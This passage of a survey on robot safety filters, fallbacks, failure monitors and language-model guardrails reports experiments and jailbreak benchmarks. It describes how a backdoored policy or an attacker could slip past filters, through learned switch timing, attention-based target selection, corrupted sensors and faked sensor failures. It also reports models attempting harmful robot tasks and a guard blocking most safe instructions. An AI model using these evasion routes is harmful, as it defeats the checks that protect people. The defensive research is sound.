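When the robot has to leave its usual path, another option is to teach the policy how to act off that path. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) present one such method, InteR-VLA, in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. They tested it on a real robot arm with two vision-language-action models and two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every test.

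All the policies started with the same 50 ordinary demonstrations. The researchers then added 150 more of one of three kinds:

- **Ordinary:** the arm takes the direct path, with any obstacles out of its way.
- **Diverse:** the arm takes curved paths or passes to the left or right, with nothing blocking it.
- **Avoidance:** an obstacle blocks the direct path, and the arm goes over it or around either side.

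A barrier-function filter corrected the actions during the tests but was not used in training. The table shows the share of 20 attempts that completed the task without a collision.

| Model and task | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Diverse, filter | Avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| π0.5, drawer | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
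| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The robot never collided in any attempt with a filter, so the differences come from whether it finished the task. With ordinary demonstrations, adding the filter reduced π0.5's overall completion rate on the drawer task from 45% to 5%. The unfiltered policy had been finishing the task after hitting the obstacle.

The varied demonstrations worked better even though the total number was the same. The diverse set is especially useful because collecting it didn't require knowing the obstacles in advance. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, the two varied sets gave π0.5 success rates of 50% and 60% on the sponge task, compared with 5% for ordinary demonstrations. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. π0.5 succeeded on the drawer task 65% of the time when it was trained on avoidance demonstrations for the sponge and ordinary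 ones for the drawer.

Huang and colleagues explain this with a result about coverage. If the new demonstrations visit states closer to those the filtered robot will encounter, adding them brings the training data as a whole closer too. The proof treats the filtered robot's states as fixed, but retraining the policy changes which states the robot visits. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof that the method works.

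The filter was still necessary. Without it, the π0.5 policies trained on varied demonstrations avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of attempts on the sponge task, and in 35% to 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

InteR-VLA changes only the outputs during deployment, but it requires further training beforehand. That training is practical for a company that already fine-tunes a downloaded model for its own robot, but it rules the method out for a defender who can't retrain the policy.

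### Conditions that the evidence supports

Changing only the outputs is likely to preserve task performance under these conditions:

- The safeguard leaves the policy's action alone unless it detects a threat or predicts a violation.
- Needless interventions are very rare or very cheap. Stopping and resetting is a poor response to an unreliable alarm unless failures are common or expensive.
- The policy trains with the filter it will later use, and the filter blocks few safe actions. There is a proof for perfect filters, while the evidence for approximate ones comes mostly from simulation.
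- If the policy is frozen, corrections keep the robot close to situations it knows. Braking along the planned path did this for a robot arm when the obstacles moved out of the way.
- If the robot has to take a detour, its training included other routes to the goal. The evidence for this covers two tasks and two models, with 20 attempts in each setting.
- The policy's own proposals are still useful. None of the experiments in this section involved a triggered backdoor. With an active backdoor, the better actions would have to come from somewhere else.

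## When changing only the outputs keeps the system safe

An output-side safeguard can prevent a violation only if some available action still avoids it. The safeguard must also act early enough and have an accurate estimate of the state, a definition of danger it can check, and a safe fallback, and any of these conditions can fail.

### Recoverable states and late alarms

Hobbs and colleagues call the states that break no rule right now the constraint set. The safe set is the smaller group of those states from which the system will never break one. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything, so it is in the constraint set, but it would have to brake at about 167g to miss the wall. At a more realistic 8 m/s², it would need about 125 m to stop, so it is outside the safe set.

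The safe set has to be invariant, which means that a system that starts inside it stays inside:

if *s*(0) is in *C*, then *s*(*t*) is in *C* for every later time *t*

Different fallbacks have different invariant sets. The largest invariant set that any controller could achieve is the viability kernel, which contains exactly the recoverable states.

A proof that a fallback works covers only the states in its invariant set, so a late alarm can defeat a fallback with no faults at all. For the car,

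distance needed = speed × delay + speed²/(2 × braking)

Suppose the car is 130 m from the wall when it becomes clear that the policy won't brake, but the detector takes half a second to confirm this. The car covers 22 m in that time. It then brakes as hard as it can and still hits the wall at about 37 mph.

Switching at the last moment is risky even without a slow detector. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, tested the Simplex architecture on several simulated machines while their policies were still learning. They measured the safety margin as

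margin = 1 − *s*ᵀ*Ps*

where the matrix *P* sets how much each kind of deviation counts. The margin is 1 at the fallback's resting point and 0 at the edge of its calculated safe region. The table shows the average number of violations over five runs.

| Margin at which the fallback takes over | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 30.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 0.2 |
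| 0.75 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The quadrotor results varied so much between runs that the differences between the first three rows mean little, but switching at 0.75 clearly helped. In theory, the fallback should have prevented every violation from anywhere inside the region. Cao and colleagues calculated that region from a linear approximation of the quadrotor's physics, which probably becomes less accurate near the edge. The quadrotor can also cross the edge between control steps.

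Switching early shrinks the region of states in which the policy has control. At a margin of 0.75, that region is half as wide in every direction. The quadrotor's state has 12 dimensions, so the region has 1/2¹², or about 1/4,000, of its original volume.

Cao and colleagues' own method, AutoSafe, blends the two controllers instead of switching abruptly:

*a* = (1 − λ) × *a*_policy + λ × *a*_fallback

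The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the margin shrinks. With the threshold at 0.5, the quadrotor had no violations and an average return of 741, compared with 50 violations and a return of 17.5 for Simplex.

However, the policy network also learns how late λ should rise, and a backdoor could exploit that. At the latest setting, the fallback's weight is only about 8% when a tenth of the margin remains. AutoSafe still gives the fallback full control at the boundary, but that may be too late, as it was for the quadrotor under Simplex. A defender using this method on an untrusted policy should set the timing independently of the policy.

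Cao and colleagues also tried a barrier-function filter, which often had no solution near the boundary. On the four-legged robot, it led to about 17,500 violations, compared with 1,900 for an unfiltered policy. They suggest that more tuning might help. Another likely problem is that their barrier functions measured only the distance to each written limit. The functions therefore described the constraint set rather than an invariant set, the same mistake as checking the cart's distance from the wall but not its speed.

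### When one decision can be fatal

Wheatman, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RADICS*, describe a Simplex-style system that works only if no single decision can cause total failure. They divide the possible states into safe, danger and failed regions. The AI controller is in charge in the safe region, and a safe controller takes over in the danger region.

The danger region has to be wide enough for the safe controller to recover. Suppose one bad decision can reduce the distance from failure by at most δ, and the distance can shrink by a further ρ before the safe controller turns things around. The AI controller can then act only when

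distance from failure > δ + ρ

If a single decision can use up the whole distance, no state meets this condition, so the safe controller would have to run all the time and the AI controller would be pointless. Wheatman and colleagues conclude that this probably rules out using this approach for self-driving cars.

The precondition is less strict for a filter that checks each proposed action, because the filter can block a fatal decision before the machine executes it. But the filter has to predict the result of the action correctly, which is fairly easy when a car is approaching a wall and much harder when the car's camera shows an unclear shape that may be a pedestrian.

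Traffic lights are a better fit for RADICS because a traffic jam builds up gradually. Wheatman and colleagues simulated a grid of four intersections. The safe controller changed the lights on a fixed timer, while the AI controller had learned to manage steady traffic from every direction. The researchers cut the traffic on all but one of the incoming roads for five minutes in the middle of the test. The AI controller handled this badly, even though there were fewer cars.

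| Controller | Average speed before (m/s) | During the change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer only | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 |
| AI only | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 |
| AI, with a switch based on current speed | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 |
| RADICS, which also predicts future speed | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 |

Predicting the slowdown allowed RADICS to switch earlier and lose less speed. Traffic still moved more slowly than under the timer during the change, because it had already begun to back up when the timer took over. Drivers can recover from that delay, but a robot that has dropped a glass can't undo the damage by switching controllers. The results also come from a single simulated scenario.

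RADICS needs a known safe controller too. Wheatman and colleagues say this controller doesn't have to be provably safe, as long as people already use it and accept its risks. The combined system should then fail no more often than the existing controller.

### Whether a warning comes in time

Predicting what a proposed action will do could give a fallback more time. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, built a monitor for robot arms that does this:

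1. A neural network compresses the current camera images into a list of numbers and gives them a risk score.
2. The policy proposes its next action or short sequence of actions.
3. A second network predicts what the list of numbers will be after those actions.
4. The monitor scores the predicted list in the same way as the current one.
5. If either score crosses its threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

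The networks learned from recordings of successful and failed runs. Nobody had to mark when each failure began, because the training target for a failed run rose from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on four combinations of policies and simulated tasks. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it flagged and the share of successes it didn't flag, was 0.800. In failed runs, the first alarm came 40.5% of the way through on average, with missed failures counted as 100%. On three tasks with a real two-armed robot, its balanced accuracy was 0.804.

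For two of the simulated combinations, the alarms were also compared with the apparent start of each failure. We can work out the false-alarm rates from the balanced accuracy.

| | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, on average | 60.9 of 75 | 46.6 of 60 |
| Successful runs wrongly flagged | 27% | 5% |
| Average warning before the failure began | 8.1% of the run | 4.5% of the run |

The failed runs lasted 535 steps, so the average warnings were about 43 and 24 steps, or roughly two seconds and one second at 20 steps per second. Many robot arms can stop in that time, but these averages include only the failures that ReAP caught. ReAP gave no warning for about a fifth of failures, much as a defense that searches for triggers gives no response to those it misses.

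The start times are also approximate, because a vision-language model estimated them from the recordings. A failure may become unavoidable before it becomes visible. For example, a gripper's hold on a glass could be too weak several steps before the glass starts to slip. To test whether a warning comes early enough, a defender would have to start the fallback when the alarm goes off and see if it works. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms on the real robots but didn't act on them.

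The monitor used the proposed actions. With OpenVLA, training the predictor without them reduced its balanced accuracy from 0.764 to 0.603. But prediction on its own raised alarms only slightly earlier. With OpenVLA, the predictor's alarms came on average 40.6% of the way through the run, compared with 45.0% for the part that used only current images. With π0, the figures were 46.1% and 46.6%. Predicting 30 steps ahead worked no better than predicting 10.

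In a test with OpenVLA, ReAP's balanced accuracy fell to 0.677 on three tasks that were not in its training data. A backdoor could cause failures unlike any in the recordings, so ReAP's results on ordinary failures may not apply to those caused by a backdoor.

### When the filter and the policy share a sensor

A filter that relies on the same corrupted camera as the policy can pass a dangerous action. If the camera placed the wall 3 m farther from the cart than it was, the policy might accelerate and the filter would pass the command.

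*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier work kept systems safe by placing the filter on the machine itself, with full information about the state. When the filter instead estimates the state from sensors, an attack on those sensors can stop it from intervening without triggering an anomaly detector.

Ordinary sensor faults can do similar damage. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) added noise to the obstacle distances that several humanoid safety filters received, without moving the simulated obstacles. For one filter, PFM, even low and medium noise greatly increased the number of steps spent in collision. Delayed obstacle updates also affected safety. The results are preliminary, but they show that a filter's performance with perfect sensing does not reliably predict its performance with faulty sensors.

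One remedy is to assume the worst case within a known error range. If the distance reading could be wrong by 1 m, the filter should treat a wall that appears to be 5 m away as 4 m away. The cart needs 4 m to stop from its current speed, so it would have to brake immediately. A wider error range requires more caution, and if the range is wide enough, the cart can hardly move.

This works only if the error stays within the assumed range, and an attacker may be able to exceed it. Giving the filter its own sensor helps if the attacker can't corrupt both sensors. For example, the filter could measure distance with a laser scanner while the policy uses a camera. If the two measurements differ, the filter can use the shorter distance.

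A filter that receives bad data can also cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a faulty navigation sensor must not lead the F-16's collision-avoidance system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore monitors its supporting components and doesn't start a recovery if one has failed. This prevents a false recovery but leaves the pilot unprotected. An attacker who could fake a sensor failure might use this rule to turn the safeguard off.

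### A filter that depends on the guarded model

KNOWS, the safety filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), takes information from the policy itself. It prevents a robot arm from hitting objects that aren't part of its task, so it has to distinguish the object the arm should pick up from the obstacles it should avoid.

Earlier filters asked a separate vision-language model to do this, which was too slow to repeat at every step. KNOWS instead reads one attention head inside π0.5. An attention head is a small part of the model that gives more weight to some areas of the image than others, and this one usually gives the most weight to the object the arm is approaching. At each step, KNOWS works as follows:

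1. Track every movable object with a camera and represent it as an ellipsoid.
2. Find the object with the most attention for its size over the last few frames.
3. Treat that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object is clearly ahead, treat them all as obstacles.
4. Use a barrier-function filter to find the smallest correction that keeps the gripper away from the obstacles.
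5. If there is no such correction, stop the arm.

Park and colleagues compared this with using no filter and with using a filter that received one obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. Each figure below is an average over four sets of simulated tasks. "Safe success" means finishing the task without a collision.

| Obstacle | Measure | No filter | Fixed position | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
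| Static, near the target | Collisions | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| | Safe success | 12% | 63% | 60% |
| Static, in the arm's path | Collisions | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| | Safe success | 20% | 56% | 54% |
| Moving | Collisions | 76% | 71% | 27% |
| | Safe success | 21% | 26% | 56% |

KNOWS did slightly worse than the fixed filter when obstacles were static, but much better when they moved. It took 49 milliseconds per step, just under the 50 available.

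The filter still allowed collisions in about a quarter or more of runs. Park and colleagues give several reasons. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow can hit something. The camera system can lose track of an object or misjudge its size. They also simplified the barrier function and describe the result as a practical margin rather than a formal certificate.

Using attention creates a more serious problem for a defender who doesn't trust the policy. KNOWS drops whichever object receives the most attention from its list of obstacles. If a backdoor made the arm swing at a vase, the attention head might well focus on the vase, and the filter would then ignore it. Park and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from the design.

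Even without an attacker, the attention is less reliable when the policy is performing poorly. In 80 runs, the amount of early attention on the correct object predicted success with an AUROC of 0.89, and runs that later failed tended to have less of it. The filter may therefore have the worst information when the arm most needs correcting. Park and colleagues expect attention to be less useful in weaker models. A defender could avoid relying on the policy's attention by using a separate model to identify the target, but that model would need to be fast enough to keep up with moving objects.

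### Dangers that a filter can check

Even with accurate sensors, a filter needs a definition of danger. Engineers often define it with a formula for distance, speed or force, but a user may want to say "avoid the wine bottle" without programming anything. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that accepts such instructions in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*.

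A neural network called the critic takes the camera images, the written constraint and the proposed action as input. It estimates the margin by which the robot will avoid breaking the constraint if it takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. If the margin is too small, the filter can respond in two ways. Nearest-action selection checks many alternatives and, among those the critic rates as safe, picks the one closest to the original action. Direct switching instead executes an action from a second network trained only for safety.

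Tabbara and colleagues tested both on 50 scenes per task. In Safe Grab, the robot moved a block to a goal. In Safe Wipe, it cleaned a dirty patch, and success was measured as the share of dirt removed. One version of the filter used cameras, while another received the exact positions of the objects and an explicit code for the constraint.

| Task and information | Response | Success | Collisions | Steps changed |
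|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab | No filter | 100% | 76% | |
| Grab, cameras | Nearest action | 40% | 46% | 18% |
| Grab, cameras | Direct switch | 46% | 44% | 18% |
| Grab, exact positions | Nearest action | 60% | 46% | 9% |
| Grab, exact positions | Direct switch | 56% | 60% | 11% |
| Wipe | No filter | 62% | 84% | |
| Wipe, cameras | Nearest action | 6% | 72% | 13% |
| Wipe, cameras | Direct switch | 5% | 66% | 11% |
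| Wipe, exact positions | Nearest action | 9% | 48% | 19% |
| Wipe, exact positions | Direct switch | 5% | 38% | 17% |

Nearest-action selection and direct switching both reduced collisions, but neither came close to eliminating them, and the robot did much less of its task. Nearest-action selection also took about 220 milliseconds per step, over four times the limit for real-time control, so the simulator had to wait for it. Direct switching took 43 milliseconds and was at least as safe with cameras, so the extra computation did not make the robot safer in that case.

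With cameras, many of the remaining collisions happened because the filter had no depth information. When the arm overlapped an obstacle in the image, the filter couldn't determine whether they were touching or one was behind the other. Better cameras might fix that. But the robot also collided in 38% to 60% of scenes when the filter had exact positions, so the learned critic was often wrong even without errors in vision or language. When two obstacles were close together, the filter could steer the arm away from one and into the other.

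The filter did respond somewhat to the constraint's wording. In a separate Safe Grab test, the arm touched the object named in the constraint in 26% of runs and an unnamed object in 74%. With objects absent from the filter's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the wording made much less difference.

Training such a filter also requires examples of violations. Tabbara and colleagues identified these using distances from the simulator, which works for touching a bottle but not for spilling a drink or leaving a stack of plates unstable. They hoped vision-language models could judge these cases. The most accurate of the eleven they tried, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56% of failures in single images, although it correctly classified 95% of safe images. A filter trained on those judgements would learn to allow many of the dangers it should prevent, though a newer model might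 do better. A collision filter also can't detect a harmful request that the robot can carry out without hitting anything.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a valid fallback only if the machine can remain safely where it stops. KNOWS stops the arm when it can't find a safe movement, but a stopped arm can't avoid a moving obstacle.

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest loiter circles as a fallback, in which the aircraft keeps turning above a clear area. The circle is an invariant set even though the aircraft never comes to rest. For spacecraft, they suggest safe orbits.

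These fallbacks need room. An aircraft flying level at speed *v* and bank angle φ turns in a circle of radius

*r* = *v*²/(*g* × tan φ)

At 50 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, an aircraft's turn radius is about 440 m, so a full circle is 880 m across. If the aircraft enters a canyon 600 m wide, it can no longer circle as a fallback, even from the middle. The filter has to act before the aircraft enters, or have another safe manoeuvre available, such as a climb.

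### Guarantees from physics and from learned components

A proof based on the machine's dynamics can cover any policy, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that it stops applying when the real machine differs significantly from the model. Engineers can allow for this by including a range of disturbances in the model and requiring the safe set to be invariant under all of them. They can then measure the quantities the proof depends on, such as braking force and delay, and check whether these stay within that range.

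Learned components usually provide weaker assurances, even when they use the same mathematics. Tabbara and colleagues' critic is based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which can guarantee safety when engineers solve its equations accurately for a known machine. Their neural network only approximates the solution, and they state that the filter doesn't guarantee safety. ReAP sets its alarm thresholds using successful runs, which can limit false alarms on similar runs but doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses.

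Many practical systems combine the two. *GUARDIAN* (2026) models the machine's dynamics explicitly but uses a neural network to estimate its state from sensor readings. It assumes that each part of the estimate is within a fixed distance of the true value:

|estimated value − true value| ≤ *e*

Engineers determine the error bound *e* by calibrating the network after training. A filter can then account for every state within *e* of the network's estimate, but its guarantee depends on the bound holding during operation. Calibration on clean images alone gives no reason to expect the bound to hold when an attacker alters the images.

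## Robots that follow instructions: checking requests, plans or movements

Input screening is easier when a robot takes spoken or written instructions, because a sentence is short and a classifier can check it for harmful meaning. But the same sentence can lead to a safe movement in one room and a dangerous one in another.

In most of these systems, a large language model receives the request, often with camera images, and writes a plan made of commands such as "pick up the cup", which other software turns into joint movements. A guard can check the request before the model plans, the plan before the robot starts, or each action just before the robot executes it. Checking the request is input filtering, while checking the plan or the actions is output-side intervention.

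### How often models refuse without a guard

In September 2026, a robot evaluation group called Robocurve published RoboHarm, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful instructions. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reports that three models each controlled a pair of real robot arms and received five hazardous instructions 20 times each. Nobody manipulated the instructions to get past the models' safety training.

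| Model | Safety refusals in 100 trials | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 34 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 6 |

Downing (2026) reported in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* that Astra attempted the harmful act in 97 of its 100 trials. There were only 22 refusals in all 300 trials. MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model, completed few of the tasks because it lacked the skill, and it cannot refuse in words.

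Fable always refused the task in which the robot had to stab a baby doll, and never refused the other four tasks. The instructions for some of those four didn't mention the danger. For example, one told the robot to pour two containers into the same cup, and only the labels showed that the mixture would be toxic.

RoboHarm used five scenes with one wording each, so the exact rates may not apply to other tasks. The records also don't fully establish whether the appliances had power or what the containers held, so the benchmark measures what the models tried to do, not how much damage they would have caused.

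### Checking the request

Marchiori, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation*, built a classifier called J-DAPT to detect jailbreaks, which are instructions that someone has manipulated to get past a model's safety training. There are many examples of jailbreaks aimed at chatbots but few aimed at robots. J-DAPT therefore learns from the chatbot examples and adapts them using ordinary, harmless data from the robot:

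1. A neural network converts the instruction and the camera images into lists of numbers.
2. A second network combines the two, so that the result reflects how the words relate to the scene.
3. The method rescales the general examples so that their numbers vary together in the same way as the robot's.
4. A classifier learns to separate safe requests from unsafe ones, giving more weight to general examples that resemble the robot's data.

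The third step uses covariance matrices, as subspace projection does:

*x*_adapted = *x* × *C*_general^(−1/2) × *C*_robot^(1/2)

When each example is a single number, this is just division and multiplication. If the numbers have a standard deviation of 4 in the general examples and 1 in the robot's data, the method divides those in the general examples by 4.

Marchiori and colleagues tested J-DAPT on self-driving cars, autonomous boats and a four-legged robot on a construction site. J-DAPT caught 98.85% of attacks on average and took about 0.08 seconds per request. In the driving test, some general-purpose models that received the same images were just as accurate but took at least 10 seconds.

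The adaptation was necessary because classifiers trained only on the general text were right 56% of the time for cars, 73% for boats and 57% for the four-legged robot, when guessing would score 50%. Just adding the images lowered accuracy to 52% for cars and 53% for boats.

Adaptation can also fail badly. With one choice of image-and-text network, J-DAPT misclassified every driving example. Marchiori and colleagues point out that reversing its answers would make them all correct. A defender could notice the problem without attack examples, because the classifier would reject every ordinary request.

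A harder problem is that a request can be dangerous without being an attack. J-DAPT's safe training examples were ordinary questions about photographs, while its unsafe ones were attempts to misuse a chatbot, so it may have learned partly to recognise how attacks are written. "Turn on the microwave" doesn't resemble an attack, but it is dangerous if there is a metal fork inside. J-DAPT receives an image that might show the fork, but its training probably didn't teach it to classify such a request as unsafe.

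The danger may also appear after the robot has accepted the request. A guard that checks only the request can't respond to a cat that jumps into a basket while the robot is lowering a dumbbell into it.

### Checking the plan with temporal logic

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present a guard called RoboGuard that checks the planner's output. An engineer first writes general rules, such as "do not harm anyone", and describes the commands the robot can execute. RoboGuard then works as follows:

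1. It receives the robot's current map, which lists places, objects and the routes between them.
2. A separate language model works out what each rule means on this map and writes the result in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time.
3. Software converts the combined rules into a state machine, which keeps track of whether the plan has broken a rule.
4. The software runs the proposed plan through the state machine one command at a time.
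5. If the plan ends in an acceptable state, the robot executes it. Otherwise, RoboGuard returns a plan specification based on the safety rules.

Suppose the map has two regions and the second is hazardous. The language model might write

G ¬goto(region_2)

where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". The state machine starts in a state called "safe". If the plan is to visit region 1 and return, it stays there and RoboGuard approves the plan. If the plan includes a visit to region 2, the machine moves permanently to a "violated" state and RoboGuard rejects the plan.

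Ravichandran and colleagues describe this as following the user's plan as closely as the safety rules allow. But their published algorithm either keeps the whole plan or replaces it with the safety specification, rather than removing only the unsafe commands.

The plan RoboGuard returns provably always satisfies the temporal-logic rules, regardless of what the planner proposed. But a language model writes those rules, so the proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. For example, the model sometimes failed to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon.

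The language model that writes the rules never receives the user's instruction, so a manipulated instruction that misleads the planner can't directly mislead this model.

In simulation, the unguarded planner carried out only 1.3% of plainly worded harmful requests. An automated jailbreak method raised the rate to 92.3%, and RoboGuard reduced it to 2.3%. When the attacker could read the guard's internal state and adapt to it, the rate was 5.2%. All the safe tasks still succeeded, although the tests included only ten kinds of safe task.

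Step-by-step reasoning made the rules much better. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time with it and 12.8% without it.

On a real wheeled robot, none of 35 harmful requests succeeded with RoboGuard, while the automated jailbreaks always succeeded without it. In one test, someone told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore at first because the map showed nobody. Once a person appeared, RoboGuard wrote a new rule and stopped the robot from approaching.

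This depends on an accurate map. Temporal logic over commands is also a poor fit for dangers that depend on speed or braking, which barrier functions handle better.

### Checking each action with generated code

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that checks one action at a time. Before the robot acts, a vision-language model lists the visible objects and their properties. It then retrieves three similar situations from a stored collection, weighting similarity of actions at 60% and similarity of circumstances at 40%. It uses these examples to write short conditions in Python.

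For the command "turn on the microwave", one condition might check whether there is metal inside. The conditions run as code, and the guard blocks the action if any of them detects a danger. The guard allows the same command when the microwave contains only food.

RoboSafe also checks the order of actions, using three kinds of rule:

- **Prerequisite:** the robot must remove the fork before it turns on the microwave.
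- **Obligation:** it must turn off the stove within a set number of steps after turning it on.
- **Adjacency:** one action must come immediately after another.

If the robot is about to break one of these rules, the guard inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan. This is a form of replanning, but it doesn't need a simulator to compare candidate movements.

In *RoboSafe*'s tests, three planning systems in a simulated home carried out an average of 84% of the hazardous instructions without the guard and 4.8% with it. The share of safe tasks they completed fell from 96% to 89% with the guard.

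The guard was less successful on long tasks with safety rules about timing. The robots completed 32% of these tasks safely, up from 8%. The only tests on a physical arm were two demonstrations, which show that the guard can run on a real robot but give little evidence of how reliable it is.

### Why a collision filter isn't enough

RoboSafe checks named actions such as "pick up", not the joint movements that carry them out. A collision filter checks the movements but has too little information to detect many of these dangers.

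Suppose a robot lowers an apple into a bowl of water without touching the sides, then lowers a phone of the same size along the same path at the same speed. A filter that receives only positions and speeds gets identical input in both cases, so it has to allow both or block both.

An engineer could add a rule that keeps phones away from water, but the filter would then need to recognise phones and water. Like any written constraint, the rule would also cover only the danger that someone had thought of.

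### Comparing six guards

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested six guards in the same simulated home, using 300 harmful instructions, manipulated in five ways, and 300 safe ones. The robot chose from 17 named skills, so even the guards at the action stage didn't check continuous joint movements.

The table shows results for guards that received only text, with GPT-4o as the planner. "Attacks missed" is the share of attacks in which the guard never intervened, and "harm done" is the share that ended in the harmful result. Time is for safe tasks, relative to having no guard.

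| Stage | Guard | Attacks missed | Harm done | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | None | | 47.7% | 1.00 |
| Request | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 40.0% | 20.1% | About 1 |
| Request | EMBGuard | 33.1% | 19.7% | 0.96 |
| Request | MADRA | 22.1% | 13.4% | 2.67 |
| Plan | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 44.4% | 21.2% | About 1 |
| Plan | EMBGuard | 38.0% | 19.6% | About 1 |
| Plan | RoboGuard | 82.1% | 23.9% | 2.77 |
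| Action | AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% | 1.03 |
| Action | RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% | 4.45 |

Llama Guard and EMBGuard are trained classifiers. MADRA has several language models debate whether a request is safe, and AgentSpec follows fixed rules.

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it barely distinguished attacks from safe instructions, intervening in about 93% of attacks and blocking 91% of safe instructions. With another planner, DeepSeek-V3.2, it intervened in 77% of attacks and 75% of safe instructions.

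This contradicts *RoboSafe*'s result that robots with the guard completed 89% of safe tasks. The two set-ups differ. Without the guard, the robot completed only 65% of safe tasks in the benchmark but 96% in the original tests. This difference doesn't explain why the guard would block nearly everything, so a defender should test it on their own tasks before relying on either figure.

More false alarms generally meant fewer completed tasks:

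| Guard | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec, actions | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard, plans with image | 11.7% | 57.9% |
| EMBGuard, plans with image | 19.4% | 50.5% |
| Llama Guard, plans | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard, plans | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe, actions | 91.0% | 11.3% |

When Llama Guard checked requests instead of plans, it blocked only 2.7% of safe instructions and missed slightly fewer attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that detailed commands can look more dangerous out of context than the request that led to them. With DeepSeek as the planner, RoboGuard blocked 3.3% of safe instructions, MADRA 5.7%, and EMBGuard 18.1% when it checked requests.

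Adding the camera image made both classifiers worse at detecting attacks. At the request stage, EMBGuard missed 64% of attacks with the image and 33% without it. The image also reduced false alarms, so it seems to have made the classifiers more likely to label any input as safe. J-DAPT's results suggest that images can help if the classifier learns to combine them with the text.

RoboGuard reduced harm by 24 percentage points, but if it intervened in only 18% of attacks, blocking them all could have reduced harm by at most 18 points. Wang and colleagues credit its replanning, which suggests that their count of missed attacks doesn't account for some cases where RoboGuard changed the plan.

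It also prevented much less harm than it did in Ravichandran and colleagues' tests. Those tests used a mobile robot and covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, while the benchmark included household dangers such as fires, poisoning and electric shocks. Rules written for one kind of robot may not cover the dangers another faces.

Earlier checks stopped attacks sooner. When Llama Guard rejected a request, the attempt ended after 2% to 6% of the time an unguarded robot would have taken. When it rejected a plan, the figure was 30% to 88%, because the planner had already run. Guards at the action stage often intervened after the robot had completed part of the task.

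The stage at which a guard checks doesn't alone determine how well it works. The guards that prevented the most and the least harm both checked actions, and each of the two classifiers allowed about the same amount of harm at both stages where it was tested. Both planners in the benchmark are much older than the models in RoboHarm, so newer planners might produce different rates.

### LEASH puts a gate at each stage

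The benchmark tested each guard alone. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, combined checks at three stages:

- **The task gate** checks the instruction and camera images before planning, and can end the task.
- **The action gate** checks each action the planner proposes. If it rejects one, the planner has to suggest another.
- **The commit gate** pauses the robot just before it opens its gripper or pours something, since these steps may be impossible to undo.

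At each gate, a fast decision model produces a safety score between 0 and 1, and the gate approves the step if the score is above a threshold. The threshold is 0.5 for the first two gates and 0.3 for the commit gate. The planner and the gates receive the same 13 safety rules.

The third gate is useful because conditions can change during an action. It may be safe to start moving a cup towards a coaster but unsafe to release it a few seconds later.

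Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH with their own benchmark, RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. Its five categories show why one check may not be enough:

| Kind of danger | Example | When a guard could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | Put a phone into water | At the request, if it receives the image |
| The route | Carry a cup past a laptop | When the planner proposes a route |
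| A sudden event | A cat jumps into the basket | During the movement |
| Instructions in the scene | A note tells the robot to do something else | When the robot's actions depart from the request |
| Earlier information | Hand over a pan that has just been heated | At the request, if it remembers the previous task |

Harm in RoboRisk includes dangerous situations that cause no damage, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. "Safe success" usually means completing the task without harm, but for dangerous tasks it means refusing or stopping in time. The table shows the simulated results.

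| Planner | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without | Safe success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
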